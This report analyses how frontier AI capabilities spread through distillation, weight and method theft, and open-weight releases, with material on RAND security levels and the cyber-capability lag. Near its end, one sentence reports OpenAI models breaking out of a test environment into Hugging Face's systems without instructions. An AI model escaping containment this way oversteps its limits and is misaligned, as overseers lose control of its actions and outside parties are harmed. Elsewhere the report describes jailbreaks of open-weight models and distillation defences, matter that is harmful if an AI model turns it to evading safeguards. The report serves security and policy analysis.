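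Distillation gives the developer more chances to intervene than the theft of weights does. A distiller has to send many requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can count them and close accounts. When a better teacher comes out, the distiller has to collect new answers to learn from it. But closing an account does not remove what the student has already learned, and the distiller may publish the student's weights.

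The legal status of distillation affects which remedies a developer or government can use, but a student model can do the same harm whether or not the stronger model's developer permitted the distillation.

### What a developer gives up to prevent it

A developer can protect a model by not offering it to the public. Anthropic had observed no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not generally available. But the developer loses sales, and people outside the chosen group cannot use the model to repair their own software.

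Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 more widely, but with stronger safeguards on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities and gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. One company's restrictions therefore do little to contain a capability if a competitor sells a similar model with fewer restrictions.

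Developers can also hide the model's reasoning, which is especially useful to a distiller because it shows how to reach an answer. Claude now gives customers a summary instead, which leaves honest customers with less information for working out why an answer is wrong. Further protections for the hidden reasoning required some software developers to change their programs, and Anthropic warns that a temporary workaround for those who have not yet done so can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers, which look for signs of distillation, could also block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. That could still mean hundreds of blocked requests in every million.

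The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, so that the student model learns less from them. But a customer suspected by mistake then gets a worse answer without knowing it. Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with invisible safeguards against a different use, certain kinds of AI development work. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. One critic, the programmer Simon Willison, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic soon made the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It had chosen invisible safeguards because visible ones take longer to get right, since people can probe them for weaknesses.

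The newer defences seem to have had a large effect. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that they had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. These figures cover only Claude, and distillers may adapt or move to other companies' models.

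Even a 99% reduction could leave a determined distiller with a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 15 billion, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, although a student model would learn less from answers without the full reasoning.

A small actor may not need a closed model, because anyone with suitable hardware can use an open-weight model as the teacher, with access to its full output probabilities and reasoning.

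## Theft of model weights and of training methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its ability, whereas distilling the model reproduces only part of it. Some thieves instead steal training methods to make their own training runs more efficient.

### What a theft costs and what it gains

In purely financial terms, a theft is worth attempting when the value of the stolen model to the thief, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of the operation. The training cost that the thief avoids is a rough guide to the model's value. If that value is $490 million, the estimated cost of training Grok 4, a $10 million operation is worth attempting when its chance of success is above about 2%.

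A much larger operation could cost more than it saved. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around $1 billion. But he expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they did not already.

A state that already has hacking teams can carry out one more operation for much less than it would cost to start from scratch. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024, estimates that a way to exploit a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state can use the same exploit in several operations. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so a government that spends on that scale has already paid for much of what it would need to steal from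 an AI company.

To run a stolen model, the thief needs enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the way its layers fit together. But the thief has only the version that was stolen, without the training data, the environments in which the model practised or the staff's knowledge of which experiments failed. When the developer finishes a better model a few months later, the thief has to break in again to get it, and by then the developer may have found and closed the way in.

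### Weights compared with methods

Stolen training methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but the theft gives no further advantage once the methods become public. The gain depends on the thief's budget. If a method doubles algorithmic efficiency, a state that spends $100 million on a training run gets a result that would otherwise have cost $200 million, and it gains as much on each later run of that size. A criminal group with $100,000 gains the equivalent of at most another $100,000, and perhaps much less, since some of the best methods save little in small runs. The group would gain far more from stealing the weights of a model that cost $490 million to produce, if it could afford to run the model.

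Training methods are also much harder to guard than weights. Someone writing out Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at one per second would need nearly 90,000 years (a comparison adapted from Brundage), whereas an engineer can explain a training technique in a sentence or two. If a developer limited the connection out of its data centre to one megabyte a second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 18 days, while copying a short document on how to train the model would take about a second.

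More people also need to know the training methods than need a copy of the weights. RAND notes that researchers and engineers have to understand a model's architecture to improve it, but most of them can use the weights through an interface without getting the file itself. A developer can therefore restrict access to its weights, but not knowledge of its methods, without stopping most of its research.

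### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It catalogued 38 kinds of attack in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems. Eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders.

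A developer has to defend against every category, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent network security helps little if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. RAND therefore defines its security levels (SL) by the attackers that a whole system should withstand.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
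| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, or skilled groups making little effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most |

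SL2 mainly requires good industry practice everywhere, and it offers little protection against the developer's own staff. At SL3, the developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and adds a second, independent layer of security. SL4 requires four such layers and hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for models in production use, a network with no connection to the outside world.

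The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and it judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach that level. The SL4 and SL5 measures are therefore informed proposals, and a developer that adopted all of them could still lose its weights.

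### Where developers stand

Most large developers now have a policy on protecting weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies and identifies weight security as a common element. The companies differ in how much they promise and how precisely.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. The Level 3 standard covers most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, or employees who can request access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, considers the exception for employees dubious, because an outsider who hacks one of those employees may get the same access.

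Anthropic had also planned a higher standard that would protect against states. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it concluded that it might be unable to meet its higher requirements alone. In its post on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible". Anthropic replaced hard commitments with a public list of goals. As of October 2026, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements by July 2027, and says it can't guarantee how effective its security will be against future attackers.

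Google DeepMind's policy recommends security roughly in line with RAND's levels SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that the policy does not specify the measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially. OpenAI's policy defines a "High" security standard, which AI Lab Watch found too vague to match to a RAND level with confidence. Its reviewer thought the standard's themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had not yet defined the "Critical" standard above it.

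Outside assessments put the leading companies' security at about SL3. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes it as broadly equivalent to that level. The essay adds that Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and had limited outgoing data through its network, although SL4 requires hardware limits. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

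These estimates are judgments by people who could not inspect the companies' systems. AI Lab Watch points out that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, so each has reason to suspect that its rivals are skimping on security. The estimates agree, however, that the leading companies are not ready for an attack by a determined state.

### Thefts on record

The known leaks of model weights began with people who already had permission to use them. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's LLaMA, which users posted online within a week of its limited release in 2023, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. The other was a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024.

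*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes later incidents at the leading companies, none of which is known to have involved stolen weights. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor. The group could use the model but is not known to have obtained its weights. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology.

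The best-documented theft of methods took place at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023. He uploaded them to a personal account while preparing to run his own AI company in China. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. This information would mainly help someone who already had a large number of chips.

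A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, a judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, describing the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Reuters; Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Ding still took two thousand pages from Google over most of a year, so a more competent thief could probably do better.

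In a more recent case, which remains unproven, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with trying to intercept conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found it about two days later. Meetings in the room often covered proprietary research and the company's technical progress, which a thief could pass on in a few sentences.

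The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that developers' weights are safe. RAND reports that most well-resourced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How efficiency changes the stakes

As costs fall, more people can afford to run a stolen model, but they also need it less because training a comparable model becomes cheaper.

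A thief who stole a model the size of Kimi K3 could run it today on a rented server for about $52,000 a month. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. If rents followed that trend, the same work would cost about $23,000 a month after two years, and better software could lower the price further. The thief would not automatically benefit from new models that do the same work with fewer weights, but could capture part of that saving by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one.

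Retraining gets cheaper much faster. The table applies the earlier formula to a model that first cost $490 million to train. It assumes that chips improve by 1.4× a year, and *r* is the yearly fall in the compute needed.

| Years after the first training run | Cost of retraining, *r* = 3 | Cost of retraining, *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $490 million | $490 million |
| 1 | $117 million | $35 million |
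| 2 | $28 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 | $6.6 million | $180,000 |

For about 2.7 years at *r* = 3, but only 1.5 years at *r* = 10, a $10 million theft that was certain to succeed would cost less than retraining the model. This period would be shorter for a thief who expected several failed attempts. In practice, it may be even shorter, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Someone who can wait that long has little reason to steal, as long as developers keep releasing such models.

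Stolen weights are therefore most valuable when the model is new or not yet released. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies first strengthen security for the models they use internally. These may be their most capable models, and some lack the usual safeguards because researchers need versions that do not refuse requests. Stealing one would give the thief the capability before the public head start had begun.

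The time a thief saves also depends on the thief's training budget. At *r* = 10, a state programme with $10 million for training would wait about 1.5 years to reproduce the $490 million model, and a criminal group with $100,000 would wait about 3.2 years. The group's wait could be several times longer if it could use only public methods and data. SL3 should stop criminals, so it prevents the larger time saving, and criminal groups are far more numerous than state programmes.

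Preventing states from stealing a model still matters, partly because the model could then reach criminal groups. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a model stolen in a targeted national attack could later leak widely.

Efficiency could also weaken the protection that comes from a model's size, since copying a larger model is easier to notice or prevent. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models would keep growing. That may hold for each year's most capable model, but if developers learn to fit the same dangerous capability into a tenth of the weights, the 18-day transfer would take less than two days.

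### A stolen model that can do research

A stolen model that could do AI research would be worth much more than one that is only a tool and gradually goes out of date, because it could help the thief build its successor. It would do some of the skilled work that ordinary stolen models can't, and might rediscover training methods the thief had failed to steal. The falling cost of retraining the original would then no longer be a good measure of the theft's value, which would depend on all the later models it made possible.

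A thief would still need chips to build a better model with the stolen one. Suppose the stolen model lets its developer build a better one in three months. A thief with a quarter of the developer's computing power might need a year, if research speed were proportional to computing power. For a state or a large company, that could be far faster than working without the stolen model. A criminal group with one rented server would gain little, because it could not run enough experiments or train the new model.

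AI Lab Watch estimates that AI able to make a company's employees ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, since compute matters more than labour. It still argues that the theft of such a model would be very damaging, because the developer could no longer slow down to work on safety without risking its lead over the thief.

For this reason, some people think SL4 would be too weak at that point. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, argues that SL4 is designed to withstand routine state operations, but that a model that could substantially speed up research would attract top-priority ones. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's policy recommends roughly SL4 even when people have largely dropped out of the research process.

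Stronger security could be needed several months before Anthropic's July 2027 target for it. The company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including in AI.

### Whether strong security is affordable

Brundage thinks developers can protect their most important weights at a bearable cost if they do not try to protect everything. He would largely give up on keeping algorithms secret. Weights are easier to protect because they are large and few people need direct access to them. Customers already use models without receiving the weights, and he argues that well-designed software and hardware could give most researchers the same kind of access.

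He offers two precedents for keeping something secure while using it. States keep nuclear weapons ready to fire while protecting them from theft. The secret keys that underpin secure websites would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. Neither comparison is exact. A key, for example, is tiny and used for a simple operation, while a popular model has to run on many thousands of chips and answer a constant stream of unpredictable requests.

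Brundage's proposed solution relies partly on confidential computing, in which chips protect data even while using it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. However, it was not ready for production in 2024, and Brundage said in 2025 that it still did not work for models of the size companies were selling. He wants governments to help pay for its development so that no company bears the whole cost.

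His aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. This gets easier every year as retraining gets cheaper. At *r* = 10, the $490 million model needs only $35 million worth of protection a year later. But even if a developer met this standard, the capability could still spread through retraining.

The main argument against strict security concerns competition. Brundage acknowledges that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival in 2025. A company that halved its speed for a year would fall six months behind schedule, enough to wipe out that lead. Strict security can also drive away researchers, and many of the people American AI companies depend on are not citizens and could not easily get a security clearance. AI Lab Watch estimates that SL5 would probably take at least a couple of years to build unless a company paid a prohibitive price,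 so a developer can't wait until it needs that level to start building it.

Attackers are also getting faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems without instructions to do so. This is evidence that AI can automate an attack. Defenders can use the same abilities to find their own weaknesses, but an attacker may need only one serious weakness that they haven't repaired.

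In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was running real work on them to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. The prototypes did not have equally strong physical security, but Anthropic planned to start running inference in isolated environments soon.

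The evidence supports Brundage on attacks by criminals and ordinary insiders, since the leading companies appear to be near SL3 and have stayed competitive. But at least for now, it supports the sceptics on top-priority operations by the strongest states. Brundage does not expect companies acting alone to stop those operations either, and RAND thinks SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies.

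## Open release and the lag behind the best closed models

No security level protects weights that their developer publishes. People who lack the skill to steal a model and the money to retrain it can download it, and so can anyone who becomes interested years later. How long they wait for a dangerous capability depends on the lag between the first model that has it and the first open-weight model that does.

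### Why a developer cannot take back a release

In early 2023, someone leaked the LLaMA weights, which Meta had offered only to researchers who applied for them. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford had published Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA was too weak to help much with a serious attack, so the leak mainly shows how hard it is to control weights once people have copied them.

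According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), releasing a model's weights permanently removes the controls that a company has over a model it sells as a service. Further training can also undo the model's refusals. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, and found it potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

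Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued that fine-tuning was becoming cheap enough to increase the danger from released weights. One reason was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is a grid of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA replaces it with

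*W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* has *d* rows but only *k* columns, and *A* has *k* rows and *d* columns. Training then adjusts 2*dk* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, that means 80,000 numbers instead of 100 million. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of about 10,000 with no apparent loss of performance. Combining LoRA with less precise storage of the weights cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold.

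Groups can also split training between machines in different places. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long.

Releasing weights matters even if training costs are falling, because people who can download a model don't have to wait until they can afford to train an equivalent. Chan and colleagues argued that this wait could be long. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would take 4.4 years.

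Chan and colleagues also expected cheaper fine-tuning to help attackers more than the states trying to stop them. States struggle to trace attacks and to reach perpetrators in other countries, and a better model does little to solve either problem. The argument is weaker where an attacker needs to teach a model a new skill, since the data for that may not be public. It is also weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

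### What has happened since 2023

Chan and colleagues thought the models of 2023 were too weak to help with a chemical attack, and worried more about the next generation. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are now strong enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

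Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published the work through Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but AISI's testers had similar success with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, overcoming its occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

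Later training can also make a released model more dangerous. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have tried to improve GLM-5.2's weights in the same way. A safety test at release therefore can't show all the capabilities a model will gain from later training.

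However, the largest open-weight models are harder to modify than LLaMA was. Kimi K3 needs a powerful server just to run, and its weights are already so compact that storing them less precisely would save little space. Fine-tuning it probably takes more than one such server, even with LoRA.

### How researchers measure the lag

The four-month lag used in earlier sections comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

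This test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

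AISI measured the lag on cyber skills by giving models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In a harder test, models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber tasks. AISI gives this test less weight because it used only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it plans badly over long tasks, not because it lacks the cyber skill for the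 next step.

Taking both kinds of test together, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Kimi K3 and later models

AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July, did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. It beat GLM-5.2, however,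 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. Epoch AI gave it 160 on the cyber version of its index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. By October, when Epoch AI published the comparison, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measurement of the lag in general ability. For each open-weight model, it counts how many days before the weights' release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

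The table compares these results with CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | AISI | Almost 7 months |
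| Kimi K3 | General | Raschka | 3 months at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Epoch AI | 6–7 months in October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Raschka | 2 months at release |
| Amazon Ergo | General | Raschka | 6 months at release |

Someone with only a home computer waits longer for frontier performance, because the leading open-weight models need a server. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

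### Why the true lag is probably longer

These measurements start from a closed model's release, but its developer has had the model for longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as the paper assumes, it had the model for 114 days before releasing Fable to the public. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag would nearly double it.

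Developers can also tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do so more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private tests. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they chose, and they attribute this partly to the better software around Fable. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. In September, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind on another of its tests, in which models interpret photos of furniture assembly.

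The lag also grows and shrinks in cycles. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into three eras, each of which began when a leading company found a new way to make models more useful. Closed models then moved ahead until other developers copied the method. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, kept its lead for 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, an open-weight model overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

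According to Cloutier and colleagues, the time to catch up has halved with each era. But three eras are very few to base a trend on, and the result depends on which model marks the start of each. For example, open-weight developers took six months to overtake GPT-5.2, another leading model from the start of the agent era. By the time others caught up with the closed leaders' first models, the leaders had released better ones.

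Extrapolating the lag is risky, as an earlier attempt shows. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to one index in June and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

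A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models lag the best closed models available to the public by about six months, in both general and cyber ability. The lag can be as short as two months just after a strong open-weight release. It is probably closer to nine months or a year if counted from when the leading developer finishes training.

### How much efficiency can explain

Many open-weight developers have roughly a tenth of the computing power of the leading companies. Suppose that one of them starts with a tenth of the training compute behind a new frontier model. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor *r* each year, and the follower's own training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the follower catches up after

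*t* = ln(10) / ln(*r* × *g*)

years. Prices don't appear in this version of the earlier affordability formula, because it counts compute in operations.

Data from Epoch AI give a rough value for *g*. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, a leading open-weight model of July 2023, with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sevenfold increase in two and a half years, or 2.2× a year. If a follower's spending grew as fast as that of the leading companies, its compute would grow about 5× a year.

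| Growth in the follower's compute | Lag at *r* = 3 | Lag at *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 12 months |
| 2.2× a year | 15 months | 9 months |
| 5× a year | 10 months | 7 months |

Nearly all of these predicted lags are longer than the measured one. With 2.2× growth and *r* = 3, six months of better methods and larger training runs would account for a factor of 2.6, leaving a factor of 3.9 unexplained. At *r* = 10, the unexplained factor would be 2.1. If the lag is only four months, the unexplained factor is 5.3 at *r* = 3 and 3.6 at *r* = 10.

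Distillation could account for most of this, since it may save a follower a factor of three to five. Copied methods probably contribute less. If the follower had only public methods, which improve by about 1.9× a year at small scales, a factor of 6.2 over four months would remain unexplained. Quickly copying the leaders' private methods would reduce that to 5.3 at *r* = 3 or 3.6 at *r* = 10, a saving of at most 1.7×. Even 1.7× may be too high, because an *r* of 10 already includes some distillation.

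A comparison of two real models gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Better methods would explain a factor of 1.7 at *r* = 3 or 3 at *r* = 10, which leaves a factor of about 4 to 7 unexplained. However, the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

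Differences in skill may explain some of the rest. xAI used about 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for Zhipu's results is that the company is very good at its work. Developers also build on one another's releases. People quoted in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* said DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap through post-training.

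### A few companies decide

The calculation explains how a follower can build a strong model, but others can only get that model if the follower publishes it. Very few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, so the lag depends on whether those few publish theirs. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the leading Chinese companies had kept their weights private, the lag would have been about twice as long.

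If every capable developer stopped publishing models, a criminal group with little money would have to retrain, distil or steal one, and retraining could take years. The models already released would still be available, however.

Some companies have moved away from open release, and others towards it. In a 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and let outside developers improve Meta's technology. By April 2026, Epoch AI noted, Meta was reportedly planning to keep the weights of its next models private, at least at first, and Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases. Baidu had moved towards open release, citing DeepSeek's success with open weights.

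Commercial interest probably explains part of this. A company that trails the leaders may find it hard to charge high prices for access, so it gives up less by publishing its models and can gain users and outside help. It gives up more as its models improve. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that capable open-weight models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the leading companies' profit margins. A company that reaches the frontier would then have a strong reason to stop publishing.

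### The case for open release

Supporters of open release value the independence it gives users. Users who have the weights can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and run it for as long as they like. A company that sells access can change or withdraw a model that its customers depend on.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes groups that built their own systems for needs the market had neglected. A New Zealand broadcaster has made speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla develops and promotes open-source software, so it has a stake in the argument, but these benefits are real.

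Open weights also help safety researchers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Researchers had to fine-tune models to discover it. AISI uses open weights for some of its research.

Another argument for open release is that if only large companies and states control capable models, they could use them to shape what the public believes. Chan and colleagues suggest that civil society groups with their own models could check facts in the media and act as public advocates. With open weights, these groups would not need a company's permission to use a model, though a large company could still run far more copies.

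Fasano and colleagues acknowledge in their criticism of GLM-5.3 that defenders also benefit from open release. A small software company that cannot get access to a restricted model can use an open-weight one to search its own code for flaws.

Most of these benefits don't require the most capable models. The cassava model fits on a phone, and researchers discovered the reversal curse with models that are now far behind today's best. The case for publishing such models is strong. It is weaker for a model that can carry out most of a cyberattack, because attackers would also gain independence from the developer. The strongest argument for releasing such a model anyway is that defenders need it too, but that argument depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

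## How governments lost control of strong cryptography

From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried to contain strong cryptography, another technology that people could publish and copy at almost no cost. Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a secret number, can read it. It is strong if an opponent without the key has no practical way to recover the message. The government first tried to control research on cryptography. When that failed, it tried to control exported products and then the keys themselves.

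### The state near-monopoly

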